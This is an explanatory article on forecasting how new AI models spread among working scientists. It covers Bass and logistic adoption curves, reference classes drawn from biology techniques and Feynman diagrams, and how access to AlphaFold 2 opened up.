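# Forecasting how fast new AI models spread among working scientists when nothing is done to change the pace

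## What is being forecast and what business as usual assumes

The diffusion of an AI model is the spread of the model, or of the ability it gives, from its makers to other users. When training ends, only the makers can use the model. A few generative models, which produce things such as text, program code or molecular structures, have become ordinary tools in scientific work, but a great many have not spread beyond a small group of users. Forecasters of diffusion try to estimate how long the spread takes in a given field of science and how much of the field the model eventually reaches. They borrow their growth curves from marketing research, where analysts have fitted them to sales of refrigerators and telephones since the 1960s. They also borrow the idea of a business-as-usual baseline from energy and climate modelling. This baseline is a projection in which present habits, trends and rules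 continue and nobody takes a new step to speed or slow the spread.

### The stages of spread

The quantity to forecast is the time from the end of a model's training until a stated share of a field's practitioners use it routinely. Practitioners are working researchers in the field, such as crystallographers or ecologists, whether or not they specialize in AI. The forecast needs to state the share because a model can reach 10% of a field years before it reaches 50%. It also needs to define "routinely", since opening a model once a month is a much lower bar than relying on it in every project. Finally, it needs to specify whether it counts users of one named model or of any model with the same ability, because a chemist who switches from last year's model to its successor would still be counted only under the second definition.

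Several events lie between the two ends of this interval, and each leaves its own kind of trace.

| Stage | What happens | How to date it |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | The developer finishes the main training run | A date in the technical report; failing that, some time before the announcement |
| Announced | The developer describes the model in public | First paper, preprint or company post |
| Reachable | Outsiders can run the model | Opening of the service, or upload of the parameters |
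| Reproduced | An independent team releases a model of about equal ability | First release that matches the original on agreed tests |
| Packaged | Someone builds a tool that needs no specialist skill | First public version of the web form, notebook or plug-in |
| In routine use | The stated share of practitioners work with it | Surveys, usage logs, methods sections of papers |

A model can be made available in one of two ways. With hosted access, users send requests to a model that runs on its owner's computers, and they never hold a copy. The owner can set a price, turn users away or shut the service down. With open weights, the owner publishes the parameters, which are the numbers the model learned in training, and anyone who has suitable hardware and the skill to use it can run and modify the model. The owner cannot recall the copies. The difference matters most to people who count independent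 holders, the sense of spread that the word "proliferation" emphasizes, because a hosted model has one holder even if it has a million users.

The stages need not follow the order of the table. A developer who publishes a model's weights on the day it is announced makes it available immediately, so nobody has to reproduce it to gain access. If the developer keeps the model private, most practitioners may not get its abilities until another team builds and releases an equivalent. The reproduction lag is the time between the original model's announcement and the equivalent's release.

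Routine use is the hardest stage to put a date on, because the counts that are easiest to make measure something else. Duede, Dolan and colleagues (2024), in *Oil & Water?*, searched the abstracts of about 77 million papers from 1985 to 2022 for a list of AI terms. Nearly 9% of the papers from 2022 contained at least one. The researchers wanted to capture every kind of engagement with AI, including philosophical criticism of it, so this figure is not a rate of adoption, meaning use of a model to produce a research result. It could also miss scientists who used a model but didn't mention it in the abstract. The researchers also measured how unevenly AI papers were distributed over journals and conferences in each of 20 fields, and found that they spread across more venues in every field over the last decade of the data. Without this check, a large number of AI papers in one specialist journal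 could be mistaken for a change across the whole discipline.

Stars, the public bookmarks that programmers give to code repositories on GitHub, are an early sign of interest in an open model. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cold-Start Forecasting of New Product Life-Cycles via Conditional Diffusion Models*, used signals like these to forecast the uptake of open language models. They report that a small fraction of releases draw most of the attention. Stars appear long before papers do, but a scientist can star a repository without ever running the code.

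The early stages can take up much of the total time. Kohli, Lehmann and Pae (1999), in *Extent and Impact of Incubation Time in New Product Diffusion*, measured the gap between the last patent before launch and the first substantial sales for 32 consumer durables. The gap averaged 8.3 years and ranged from zero for the electric knife to 23 years for the dishwasher. Products with longer gaps also tended to take longer to reach peak sales afterwards (a correlation of 0.68). The 8.3-year average does not apply to AI models, because software does not need factories or a dealer network. The correlation might partly apply, since some obstacles that hold a product back before launch, such as complexity or missing infrastructure, continue to slow it after launch.

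### Business as usual as a condition

A business-as-usual forecast is conditional. For example, if developers keep their release habits, costs and funding follow their present trends, and current rules stay in force, then half the field will use the model by a certain date. An unconditional forecast also requires the probability that these conditions hold. Suppose there is a 60% chance that half the field will use the model within five years under business as usual, and a 70% chance that business as usual lasts that long. The overall probability is then 42%, plus the chance that the conditions fail and half the field uses the model by then anyway.

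"Business as usual" can suggest that nothing changes, and energy modellers have argued over this point. The International Energy Agency (IEA) builds its yearly World Energy Outlook on several scenarios, and *Scenarios in the World Energy Outlook 2025* (2025) explains two of them. The Current Policies Scenario is based on laws and measures that governments have already enacted. The Stated Policies Scenario adds policies that governments have signalled, after allowing for the obstacles those policies face. For example, both scenarios include Japan's standards, which aim to cut the fuel use of new cars from 5 litres per 100 km in 2016 to about 4 in 2030. After 2030, new cars stay at about 4 litres under Current Policies but keep improving under Stated Policies, to about 3 litres in 2050.

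People disagree about which of these scenarios should be called business as usual. Carbon Brief's *IEA: Fossil-fuel use will peak before 2030* reports that American critics called the Stated Policies Scenario "disconnected from reality" and described "business as usual" as the likely course. One critic, the National Center for Energy Analytics, complained in *The Return of Realism in Global Oil Forecasts* that none of the agency's 2024 scenarios followed the path "that was actually unfolding". The IEA dropped Current Policies in 2020 and restored it in 2025, but warned that "business as usual" would be a misleading label for it. The IEA argued that new energy technologies are already spreading at scale, so business as usual would mean that the change continues and in places speeds up. Current Policies tends to show slower uptake than recent years have seen. Both sides appeal to the path already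 under way but disagree about what that path is. Climate scientists have had a similar argument. Mann (2020) objected, in *The STORY about the 'business as usual' story is misleading*, when Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters put the warming from business-as-usual burning of fossil fuels at about 3°C, below the 3–5°C that people usually cited.

The IEA's reading makes more sense for the spread of AI models. If the price of running a model has halved every year, a forecaster who holds it at today's level is predicting a break in the trend, so costs should continue to change at their present rate. A law has no rate of change to extend, so the natural choice is to keep current rules and leave out bills still under debate. A company that published the weights of its previous two models but withheld those of its newest has no obvious release habit to extend, so the forecaster should run the projection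 twice, once assuming the company publishes future weights and once assuming it withholds them.

Events can depart from a baseline without discrediting it. The IEA built its 2025 scenarios on that year's data and policies, before the Hormuz crisis. According to the IEA's *As an unprecedented shock reshapes the energy world* (2026), the size of the eventual change depends on how long the shock lasts. Evans (2026), in *IEA: 'Largest energy shock in history' is 'turbocharging' electrification*, reports that the agency stresses "profound uncertainty" in its newest Outlook. A gap between the 2025 scenarios and energy use in 2026 is therefore poor evidence against the modelling and more useful as a rough measure of the crisis's effect.

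This defence is easy to abuse because some condition always changes. A forecaster can guard against that by listing in advance the events that would void the baseline, such as the closure of an AI model's only hosted service. If scientists had the access that the forecaster assumed, at the assumed price, and chose not to use the model, then the forecast was wrong.

### The logistic and Bass curves

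Adoption usually starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off, so a graph of users over time looks like a stretched S. Two equations produce most of the curves in the literature.

The logistic curve comes from

dF/dt = kF(1 − F/L)

where F is the share of the field that uses the model at time t, k is the growth rate and L is the ceiling, the share that will ever use it. Growth is proportional to the number of current users and to the room left below the ceiling. While F is small the bracket is close to 1, and use doubles every ln 2/k years. Growth is fastest when F reaches half of L. The equation has no way of getting started from zero, so the forecaster has to put in a first group of users by hand.

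Frank Bass, a marketing scientist, removed that gap in 1969 with

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

Here F is the share of eventual adopters who have already adopted, and multiplying it by L gives the share of the field. The coefficient p is the rate at which people adopt on their own account, while q measures how strongly earlier adopters draw in later ones. Langrené, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The dynamics of innovation diffusion*, give the solution:

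F(t) = (1 − e^(−(p+q)t)) / (1 + (q/p)e^(−(p+q)t))

New adoptions per year peak at t = ln(q/p)/(p + q), provided that q is larger than p.

The averages often quoted in marketing studies are p = 0.03 and q = 0.38 a year. With these values, new adoptions peak at ln(q/p)/(p + q) = 2.54/0.41 = 6.2 years, when 46% of eventual adopters have adopted. The share is under 4% after one year and 15% after three, and it does not reach 90% until almost year twelve.

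The averages come from *A Meta-analysis of Applications of Diffusion Models* (Sultan, Farley and Lehmann, 1990), which pooled 213 applications of such models from 15 articles. The attribution is right, since Kohli, Lehmann (who also worked on the meta-analysis) and Pae repeat both numbers, and *Forecasting the Diffusion of an Innovation Prior to Launch* (Albers, 2004) cites them as the meta-analysis's main result. It is less clear how typical the numbers are, because several researchers had analysed the same data and the 213 applications therefore cover fewer than 213 separate innovations.

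Other averages give quite different dates. Bass's original 11 durables had a mean p of 0.0167 and a mean q of 0.33, which put the peak at 8.6 years. Kohli and colleagues found means of 0.0076 and 0.2759 for their 32 durables. They call these similar to the earlier figures, but the formula then puts the peak at 12.7 years, and the products actually took 19.6 years on average. Part of the discrepancy comes from averaging, because a few very fast products, especially the electric knife, raise the mean p, while the median is only about 0.0015. Kohli and colleagues also included only successful products, so applying these averages to a new AI model assumes that it will succeed.

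Another difficulty is choosing the starting date. In the Bass equation, social influence works from the first day, but Muller and Peres note in *Innovation Diffusion* that real products often go through a longer slow period before growth takes off. Two products with the same p and q can still take off years apart. A forecast that runs from the end of training therefore has to add the early stages separately and start the curve only when practitioners can get access to the model. Muller and Peres also describe research on 12 product categories in which takeoff came sooner over the decades, but growth after takeoff did not speed up from one generation of a technology to the next. If AI models follow the same pattern, old data will be a better guide to how steep the curve is than to how long it takes to start.

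Muller and Peres explain that an extended Bass model with terms for price and advertising reduces to the original equation when both change at a constant percentage rate. The fitted p and q then already reflect a steady fall in price, so a forecaster who adjusts for it separately counts it twice. The basic equation has no term for people who give up a tool, though Langrené and colleagues describe a variant that does. If many scientists try a model and drop it, routine use can fall well short of the curve.

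### Why the ceiling is hard to estimate

The ceiling can move a forecast date more than any other input. With the same average p and q, a quarter of the field will be using the model 4.2 years after the curve starts if everyone eventually adopts, 6.6 years if the ceiling is half the field, and 10.3 years if it is 30%. If the ceiling is 20%, adoption never reaches a quarter of the field.

Early data contain little information about the ceiling, L. Dividing the logistic equation by F gives the proportional growth rate, k(1 − F/L). When 3% of a field uses a model and the ceiling is 30%, this rate has fallen by only a tenth from its initial value, and ordinary survey error easily hides a change that small. The table compares two logistic curves that both start from 1% of the field.

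| Year | Ceiling 30%, k = 0.74 | Ceiling 90%, k = 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| 3 | 7.2% | 7.6% |
| 5 | 17% | 24% |
| 10 | 29% | 83% |

After three years, an analyst could say with some confidence that k is near 0.7 but would have almost no grounds for choosing between the ceilings.

Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997), in *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models*, found the same weakness in real data when they refitted the Bass model to twelve innovations as later observations came in. Each 10% rise in observed adoption went with a rise of about 5% in the estimated ceiling and a fall of about 10% in q. The estimated ceiling was often close to the latest adoption total, so the curve seemed about to flatten wherever the data stopped. In simulations with realistic noise, the estimated ceiling could be 20% too low and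 q 30% too high. Early data therefore give a better estimate of the growth rate than of the ceiling, but that estimate can still be too high.

More elaborate fitting has a mixed record. When Van den Bulte and Lilien added free parameters to the forecasting model, the estimates drifted more. Langrené and colleagues cite work in which a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on natural selection, gave unbiased estimates from sales before the peak. A better search helps when the fitting procedure has settled on a poor solution, but not when two curves pass through the same points. Albers notes that the estimated ceiling becomes stable only once the data include the peak, which takes six years in the worked example. Until then, it is safer to set the ceiling from other evidence, such as the share of a field whose work involves the problem the AI model solves, and to publish dates for more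 than one ceiling.

### Four families of method

The simplest approach is to fit a curve to a model's own record of use and extend it, as one can do with papers that used AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's predictor of protein structures. This approach needs several years of data. Kohli and colleagues describe the Bass model as excellent at reconstructing the past but unreliable on its own early in a product's life.

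A forecaster without that record can turn to a reference class, a set of similar past cases whose outcomes serve as a first estimate. Statistical versions treat the past cases as a prior and revise it as data on the new case arrive. Zhou and colleagues trained a machine-learning forecaster on past trajectories and facts known at launch, such as the organisation behind a release and the conditions of access. Its forecasts for Intel microprocessors and open language models were more accurate than those from Bass curves and Bayesian updating. The method's weak point is the choice of cases. Albers recounts a study of 20 products that explained 85% of the variation in diffusion by traits such as cost savings and technical risk, but whose predictions for products held out of the analysis were unsatisfactory.

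Models of cost and access start from the obstacles at each stage. As a hypothetical example, if an equivalent AI model costs $10 million to train and the cost halves every year, a laboratory with $100,000 to spend can afford it in about 6.6 years. This method gives the earliest date at which a group could act, though the group may not want to. Its advantage is that forecasters can include changes in price or release terms directly in the calculation.

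When a tool is too new to have a close precedent, forecasters have to rely on expert judgement, as the LEAP panel did in forecasting AI use in scientific papers. Experts can consider facts that aren't yet in any dataset, but they are prone to misjudge who will want a product. Albers writes that when mobile phones were new, T-Mobile thought the market would be limited to busy business people, but millions of teenagers with time to spare later became customers.

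## Laboratory techniques and physics methods before generative AI

Researchers have traced year by year how some methods spread among scientists before generative AI. The lags in adopting a set of biology techniques can serve as a reference class. In physics, historians reconstructed how one method of calculation passed from person to person, which helps explain why such lags occur.

### Forecasting from past cases

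The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky laid the groundwork for reference-class forecasting in the 1970s. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, describes three steps. The forecaster chooses a class of past cases that is large enough for statistical analysis but narrow enough that the cases are comparable to the new one, works out the distribution of their outcomes, and then places the new case in that distribution.

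Flyvbjerg illustrates the method with a story from Kahneman. A team writing a school curriculum in Israel guessed it would finish in 18 to 30 months. One member, an expert on curricula, then tried to recall how similar teams had fared. About 40% had given up, and the rest had taken seven to ten years. Kahneman's team took eight more years, and schools rarely used the curriculum.

The forecast should include the 40% as well as the seven to ten years. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) recommends a reference class that includes unsuccessful projects. *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (2017) points out that the method assumes the new case will do no better or worse than similar ones did. Flyvbjerg concedes that a suitable class is harder to find for new and unfamiliar technologies.

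### Twenty-two techniques in biology

A study by the research firm Gryphon Scientific is close to a ready-made reference class for scientific tools. In *The Accelerating Pace of the Democratization of Biotechnology* (*Nature Biotechnology*, 2019), Jackson, Sumner and colleagues traced 22 techniques that began between 1937 (protein purification) and 2012 (the gene-editing method CRISPR). For security reasons, they wanted to know how soon a technique passes from a few well-funded specialists to people with little training or money.

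For each technique, they searched papers, government reports, company histories and university course materials for milestones, and counted the years from the first demonstration to each one. The milestones were the first use in another laboratory, the first use in another experimental system, the first commercial product, the first company to perform the technique for a fee, and the first university laboratory class. They also rated, on a four-level scale, how much skill and money a user needed at each milestone.

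| Rating | Skill needed | Money needed |
|---|---|---|
| Very high | Several people with postgraduate or industrial experience | Access to several existing laboratories |
| High | Postgraduate or industrial experience | Access to an existing facility |
| Medium | A bachelor's degree or equivalent experience | Enough to buy some equipment, such as a 5-litre fermenter |
| Low | School biology | No facility; improvised equipment will do |

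Other laboratories reproduced 17 of the 22 techniques within a year and all of them within four. The later milestones took much longer.

| Milestone | Techniques with a date | Median lag, years | Forecast for a technique new in 2020 | Forecast for 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another laboratory | 22 | 1 | – | – |
| Another experimental system | 18 | 3 | – | – |
| Commercial product | 22 | 7 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
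| Medium skill | 22 | 7 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| University class | 21 | 12 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| Low money | 14 | 12 | 3.9 | 3.0 |
| Low skill | 17 | 13 | 4.3 | 3.3 |
| Paid service | 19 | 16 | 2.2 | 1.5 |

From these figures, the researchers concluded that a technique introduced in 2020 would reach people with little skill and few resources in less than 4.5 years, and one introduced in 2030 would reach them in less than 3.5 years. A paid service would appear in less than 2.5 years.

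The forecasts come from an exponential regression, which assumes that the lag shrinks by a constant percentage for each later year of origin. Refitting the low-skill lags gives

L = 4.3 × 0.974^(Y − 2020)

where Y is the year in which the technique began and L is the lag in years. Each later year of origin takes about 2.6% off the lag, so the lag halves every 26 years.

The published lags give a 95% confidence interval of about 2.6 to 7.2 years around the 4.3-year estimate of the typical lag for a technique new in 2020. The range for a single new technique is wider, about 1.5 to 12 years, because individual techniques vary around the typical lag. A forecast for one particular tool needs the wider range.

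Jackson and colleagues' skill and money ratings largely track the arrival of kits and courses. For 11 of the 17 techniques with a low-skill date, that date falls in the same year as the first university class. For 13 of the 22, the medium-skill date coincides with the first commercial product. The ratings are therefore less independent of the dated milestones than they seem, which weakens the reassurance Jackson and colleagues took from finding similar trends in both.

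None of the milestones measures how many people use a technique. One university class can show that beginners can perform it, even if few people outside the class ever do. Beumer (2021), in *Democratizing biotechnology requires more than availability*, objected to the word "democratization" for a different reason. Scholars of the subject use it to mean giving the public a say in which technologies scientists develop and how society governs them. Jackson and colleagues replied that they had meant only wide availability. Their study dates the reproduction and packaging stages of spread but does not estimate when half of a field uses a technique.

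### Right truncation and the apparent acceleration

The researchers chose the 22 techniques because biologists now use them widely. This leaves out techniques that failed, as well as recent ones that will succeed slowly but haven't yet. Statisticians call the second problem right truncation, which means that a case can enter the data only if its outcome occurred before the data were gathered. *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic* (Seaman, Presanis and Jackson, 2021) gives an example from the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Among people who had died by 5 April 2020, those who fell ill on 31 March had necessarily died within five days. Their illness would look shorter than that of people who fell ill on 20 March, even if the disease ran the same course in both groups.

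The same thing can happen to laboratory techniques. Suppose that biologists invent four techniques at the start of each decade, and that the four always take 5, 15, 25 and 35 years to reach non-specialists. In 2020 an analyst records the techniques that have reached them.

| Year of origin | Years available by 2020 | Lags the analyst can see | Average lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 40 | 5, 15, 25, 35 | 20 |
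| 1990 | 30 | 5, 15, 25 | 15 |
| 2000 | 20 | 5, 15 | 10 |
| 2010 | 10 | 5 | 5 |

The average time techniques take to reach non-specialists seems to fall by five years a decade, although the actual time has not changed. An analyst who extended this trend would predict that techniques invented in 2020 reached non-specialists immediately.

Seaman and colleagues review ways to correct the bias, one of which works backwards from the longest lag. In this example, only the 1980 group has had time to show a 35-year lag, and one of its four techniques did, so the method estimates that a quarter of techniques take 35 years. The 1980 and 1990 groups have both had time to show 25-year lags. Together they have six techniques with lags of 25 years or less, and two of those took 25 years. The estimated share for 25 years is therefore a third of the remaining three quarters, which is also a quarter. Repeating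 the calculation for the shorter lags gives a quarter for each lag, which matches the true shares.

The correction works only if the records go back far enough. If they began with the 1990 group, the same procedure would assign a third of techniques to each of the 5-, 15- and 25-year lags and miss those that take 35 years. Seaman and colleagues explain that researchers cannot determine from data of this kind what share of cases take longer than the longest period observed. Researchers can estimate that share by fitting a curve to the shorter lags, but the estimate comes from the curve's assumed shape.

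The recent biology data show signs of the problem. The list contains three gene-editing methods: zinc-finger nucleases (2001), TALENs (2010) and CRISPR (2012). Only CRISPR has a low-skill date, four years after it began. The researchers found no evidence that the two older methods had reached that level, so the regression includes only CRISPR, the fast case. But removing CRISPR changes the forecast only slightly, raising the lag for a technique new in 2020 from 4.3 years to about 4.7.

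Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that they included only techniques that progressed, and recent ones only if they progressed quickly. They consider this limitation minor because the trend holds across the whole period. Their reasoning is sound for older techniques. In the invented example, groups from 1950, 1960 and 1970 would all average 20 years, just like the 1980 group. Truncation cannot easily produce a trend among techniques that have all had ample time to progress, so such a trend would be good evidence of real acceleration.

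The techniques that began by 1985 all had more than 30 years to reach the milestones. In a refit to these techniques alone, the low-skill lag still shrinks with later years of origin, but by 2.0% a year instead of 2.6%, and the forecast for 2020 rises to 6.2 years. With only 11 techniques, the confidence interval for that typical lag runs from about 2 to 21 years, and the trend falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. The evidence for the trend in paid services is much stronger and meets that standard, although the forecast for 2020 rises from 2.2 years to 3.9.

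Another check counts how many techniques reached the low-skill level within ten years, using only those begun by 2001 so that each had at least ten years to do so. Of the 14 techniques that began before 1990, only the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which copies DNA, reached that level in time. Of the six that began between 1991 and 2001, four did. Missing dates for techniques on the list cannot explain such a large difference.

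Techniques missing from the list might explain part of it. The study could include a technique from 1950 that took 50 years to become popular, but not one from 2000 that will take just as long. Such slow successes occur. In *Anatomy of scientific evolution*, Yun, Kim and Jeong (2014) measured how long scientific words took to become common in English books (at least one word in ten million). "Biofuel" took 58 years and "toxicologist" 166. A word can become common for reasons other than use of the thing it names, but a survey taken 20 years after either word appeared would have missed its later success. Yun and colleagues also found that words came to spread faster over the past two centuries, though slow recent words are missing from that comparison too.

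Errors in the dates could make the forecast too slow or too fast. Jackson and colleagues point out that a searcher who overlooks early evidence records the milestone too late, so the true lags may be shorter than the published ones. But they searched online, where a course taught in 1965 has probably left fewer traces than one taught in 2005. If so, the error is larger for older techniques, and the acceleration looks stronger than it was.

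Some acceleration is therefore likely, especially in paid services, but its size is uncertain. It would fit the research on consumer products, which found that takeoff came sooner over the decades. For the low-skill milestone, about four to six years is a better central estimate than "less than 4.5". That range covers only techniques that succeed. If 40% of new techniques never reach non-specialists, the same as the share of curriculum teams that gave up, half of all techniques will have reached them only when 83% of the successful ones have. On the published trend line, that takes about seven years instead of 4.3. Nobody has measured the failure rate for laboratory techniques, and the study cannot be used to estimate it because it looked only at successes.

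### How Feynman diagrams spread

The milestones reveal little about how a technique spreads from one laboratory's success to routine use across a field. Epidemiologists have equations for a similar process, and the historical records of theoretical physics after the Second World War are good enough to test them. Feynman diagrams are line drawings of particle interactions that help physicists keep track of the terms in long calculations, which can number nearly a thousand in quantum electrodynamics. Richard Feynman devised the diagrams in the late 1940s, and Freeman Dyson showed how to use them systematically.

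Bettencourt, Cintrón-Arias and colleagues fitted epidemic models to the number of authors who used Feynman diagrams in the United States, Japan and the Soviet Union in *The power of a good idea* (2016; journal version 2006). They counted these authors by going page by page through each country's main physics journal. Citation searches would have misled them because many early authors cited Feynman or Dyson without using the diagrams, and by the early 1950s many used the diagrams without citing either. The counts cover 1949 to 1954 for the United States and Japan, and 1952 to 1959 for the Soviet Union.

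An epidemic model divides a population into compartments and describes how people move between them. Bettencourt and colleagues used five:

- **Susceptible (S):** physicists who could take up the diagrams but have not met them.
- **Exposed (E):** those who have met the diagrams and are still learning.
- **Infected (I):** those who use the diagrams in published work.
- **Skeptics (Z):** those who have turned against them.
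- **Recovered (R):** those who have used the diagrams and stopped.

The simplest version with a period of learning has three equations:

dS/dt = Λ − βSI/N − μS

dE/dt = βSI/N − εE − μE

dI/dt = εE − μI

N is the total population and Λ is the number of new potential users who arrive each year, mostly graduate students. The contact rate β combines how often physicists meet and how likely they are to pass on the idea when they do. On average, learning takes 1/ε years and a physicist stays in the population for 1/μ years. Without arrivals, departures or a learning period, the model reduces to the logistic curve, with N as the ceiling.

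"Contact" here means dealing repeatedly with other users, rather than just reading a paper or hearing a talk. Almost every adopter in the three countries had such contact before publishing with the diagrams. The researchers knew of only one case in which a few physicists had learned the method well enough from articles or textbooks alone. In each country, more than 80% of early adopters were graduate students or postdoctoral researchers, and older physicists mostly kept to the methods they knew.

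Some senior physicists resisted Feynman diagrams. Lev Landau kept them out of his Moscow seminar in the early 1950s, and for several weeks J. Robert Oppenheimer held up Dyson's efforts to promote them at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. In the equations for the diagrams' spread, each new skeptic leaves the pool of potential users, as a vaccinated person does in a disease model.

The version with both learners and skeptics fitted best overall. Its average error was about 1.5 authors per data point in each country, while the model without learners or skeptics had an average error of 2.8 for the American counts. In the larger model, users can also speed up the progress of people who are already learning.

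| Estimate | United States | Japan | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact rate β, per year | 0.50 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| New potential users per year (Λ) | 48 | 12 | 18 |
| Average number of people one user converts (R₀) | 15 | 65 | 25 |
| Learning time in the simpler model without skeptics | 3–4 years | 5–6 months | 7–8 months |

R₀, the basic reproductive number, is the number of people one user would convert over a career in a population new to the idea. It is large because physicists keep using a good method for decades, even though contact rates are low by the standards of infectious disease.

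Japan had the highest contact rate in every version of the model, plausibly because a new association of particle theorists circulated a newsletter and unpublished papers, and the expanding universities sent young physicists to posts around the country. Soviet physicists had lost informal contact with American colleagues just months before Feynman and Dyson introduced the diagrams. Adoption in the Soviet Union approached the Japanese and American rates only after long face-to-face visits began in 1955.

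The general pattern is more trustworthy than the individual numbers. The best model has 12 adjustable parameters for each country, and for the United States at least five of them ended up at or very near limits the researchers had set in advance. One is the departure rate μ, which stopped at its lower limit of 0.025 a year. This implies a 40-year career with the diagrams, which is impossible to confirm from six years of data. R₀ is roughly β divided by μ, so it is also uncertain. Its average estimate for Japan is 17 in the simplest model, 105 in the model with learners and 65 in the one with skeptics.

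The learning times are also doubtful. Bettencourt and colleagues were surprised by the short estimates for Japan and the Soviet Union, since most authors in the data were graduate students who had trained for years before publishing. The data were also not enough to determine how far the diagrams would eventually spread. Fits in which the skeptics eventually won were about as good as fits in which the adopters won. The researchers kept only the second kind because they knew the outcome, which a forecaster in 1954 would not have known.

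In *Population modeling of the emergence and development of scientific fields*, Bettencourt, Kaiser and colleagues (2008) applied a similar model to six other topics: cosmological inflation, cosmic strings, prions, H5N1 influenza, carbon nanotubes and quantum computing. Estimated learning times ran from 1.4 to 5 years, roughly the length of a doctorate or a postdoctoral post. The contact rate was highest for the two theoretical topics (13.4 and 4.5 a year) and lowest for prions and nanotubes (0.7 and 1.0), which depend most on laboratory work. The researchers suggest that mastering a pencil-and-paper technique is easier than building and running a laboratory.

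This later study gives weaker evidence that repeated contact is important. The term for contact between learners and established users was close to zero for most topics, with prions the clear exception. Either personal contact mattered less in those fields or the equations described it badly. The Feynman diagram evidence is stronger on this point because it comes from letters, lecture notes and interviews as well as the fitted curve.

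The models cannot forecast when a slow-growing field will take off. Research on quantum computing grew very slowly for more than 20 years, then took off in the 1990s. To fit this history, the researchers manually started the supply of new potential users in 1990, a date that a forecaster in 1985 could not have known. This limitation is consistent with the advice in *Knowledge epidemics and population dynamics models for describing idea diffusion* (2012) that epidemic models best suit the expansion stage of growth.

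### Which lessons apply to software

The one-year median for reproduction is a poor guide to how quickly others can reproduce an AI model, whether or not the developer publishes the weights. A biologist who read about a new technique could usually repeat it with ordinary equipment. Copying an AI model takes only hours if its weights are public. When the developer withholds them, a paper describing the model may not help much, because an outside team still has to assemble the data and pay for the training. The lag then depends on training costs and on how much the developer has disclosed.

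Packaging probably reduces the skill needed to use AI models, as it did for laboratory techniques. A technique often became usable by people with a bachelor's degree in the same year that a company started selling a product for it. A web form or notebook can do the same for a model that otherwise takes programming skill to install. Hosted access resembles a paid laboratory service, since the customer needs money but little skill. A company can open such a service on the day it announces a model, so even the forecast of 2.2 years is too long for models that their owners choose to offer, though it could be too short for models they withhold.

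Public software also changes the early part of the growth curve. In the epidemic equations, new users come only from contact with existing ones, so a method with few users spreads slowly at first. Public software is available to everyone at once, and scientists can start using it without knowing another user. The Bass model represents this independent adoption with a coefficient, p. For Feynman diagrams in their first years, p was close to zero. For a public model with a simple interface, it could be large, which would remove much of the slow start.

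Even when copies of a model are free, scientists need time to learn to use it. A chemist can run a model within minutes but may need months to find out which of its answers to trust, and colleagues who have already made the mistakes can shorten that time. The 1.4 to 5 years in the epidemic fits are too long for learning one tool, since they include the training of a new researcher. They are more relevant where a scientist has to enter a new specialty to use the output. Free copies also don't remove the cost of laboratory work. If a model proposes 100 proteins, someone still has to make and test them.

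The long working life of a method is the feature least likely to carry over to AI models. Physicists could use Feynman diagrams for a whole career, which made R₀ so large. AI models stay in use for much less time, and for language models that time appears to be getting shorter. At the American contact rate of 0.5 a year, users who drop a tool after two years each recruit about one new user, so the user base barely grows. If those users move to a better model with the same ability, use of that ability can keep spreading even as individual models gain and then lose users.

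## AlphaFold 2: free code and a free database

AlphaFold 2 avoided most of the delays that slowed laboratory techniques because its owner gave away the model and a vast database of its results. The model predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids, the small molecules that make up the protein's chain. The shape largely determines what the protein does in a cell. Finding the shape by experiment can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more, according to *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026).

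AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's structure from an amino acid sequence that the user supplies. It first searches for related sequences in other organisms. Statistical patterns across these sequences suggest which amino acids lie close together in the folded protein. A neural network uses these patterns to place each amino acid in space and gives each placement a confidence score from 0 to 100. Protein designers can use AlphaFold 2 to check how a proposed sequence would fold, but they need another source for the sequence itself, such as AlphaProteo, a separate DeepMind model.

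### How access opened up

DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2's results in November 2020 at CASP, a contest in which teams predict structures that experimenters have solved but not yet published. The model reached a median score of 92.4 out of 100. The contest's assessors had long treated 90 as equivalent to experimental accuracy, and until 2016 the winning teams had rarely averaged more than 40. Outsiders could not yet run the model, but they gained access over the next 20 months.

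| Date | Step | Barrier that fell | What still stood in the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2020 | DeepMind shows the result | Doubt that prediction could match experiment | No access for outsiders |
| July 2021 | DeepMind publishes the code | The cost of developing and training a model | Hardware and the skill to install it |
| July 2021 | First database, 365,000 structures | Money, hardware and most of the skill, for the proteins covered | Most proteins were missing |
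| By November 2021 | ColabFold runs in a browser | Hardware and programming skill | Memory limits on large proteins |
| December 2021 | 560,000 more structures | The same as for the first database, for most well-studied proteins | Less-studied proteins |
| July 2022 | Over 200 million structures | The same, for nearly all catalogued proteins | New sequences and protein complexes |

The code alone would have helped mainly specialists. Running it required more than two terabytes of storage for the sequence databases, plus a graphics processor (GPU) with a lot of memory. Searching for related sequences could take hours for a single protein.

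The database removed these requirements for anyone whose protein was in it. A biologist could look up a structure on a website run by DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute (EMBL-EBI) without installing anything. Fortune (2022) reported that the first release covered almost all human proteins, only 17% of which previously had known structures. About 36% of the human structures were high-confidence predictions, so users still had to judge how far to trust each one.

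ColabFold made predictions accessible for the remaining cases, such as a newly sequenced protein or a mutated version of a known one. *ColabFold* (Mirdita, Schütze and colleagues, 2022) describes moving the slow search to a shared server with a program that works 40 to 60 times faster. The neural network then runs on free GPUs through Google's Colaboratory, a service for running code in a browser. ColabFold was almost as accurate as AlphaFold 2, averaging 0.887 on the contest's proteins compared with 0.888, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. RoseTTAFold, a rival open model whose makers had independently reproduced many of AlphaFold 2's ideas, averaged 0.754 when run through ColabFold.

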